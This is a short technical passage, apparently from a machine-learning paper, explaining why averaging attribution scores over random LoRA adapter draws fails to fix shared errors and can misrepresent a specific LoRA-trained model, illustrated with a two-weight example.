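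Averaging can't correct errors that every draw shares, such as those from leaving the same layers without adapters or from a warm-up sample that missed a rare behaviour. Drawing a new warm-up sample for each adapter would help with the rare behaviour, but not with the layers that lack adapters. Averaging also wouldn't stop cross-entropy gradients from shrinking as the model becomes confident.

When the aim is to explain one particular LoRA-trained model, its own A is part of that model, and averaging over other draws can give the wrong answer. In the two-weight example, the two adapters give scores of 1 and −1, which average to 0. That average is correct for full fine-tuning but wrong for both LoRA models.
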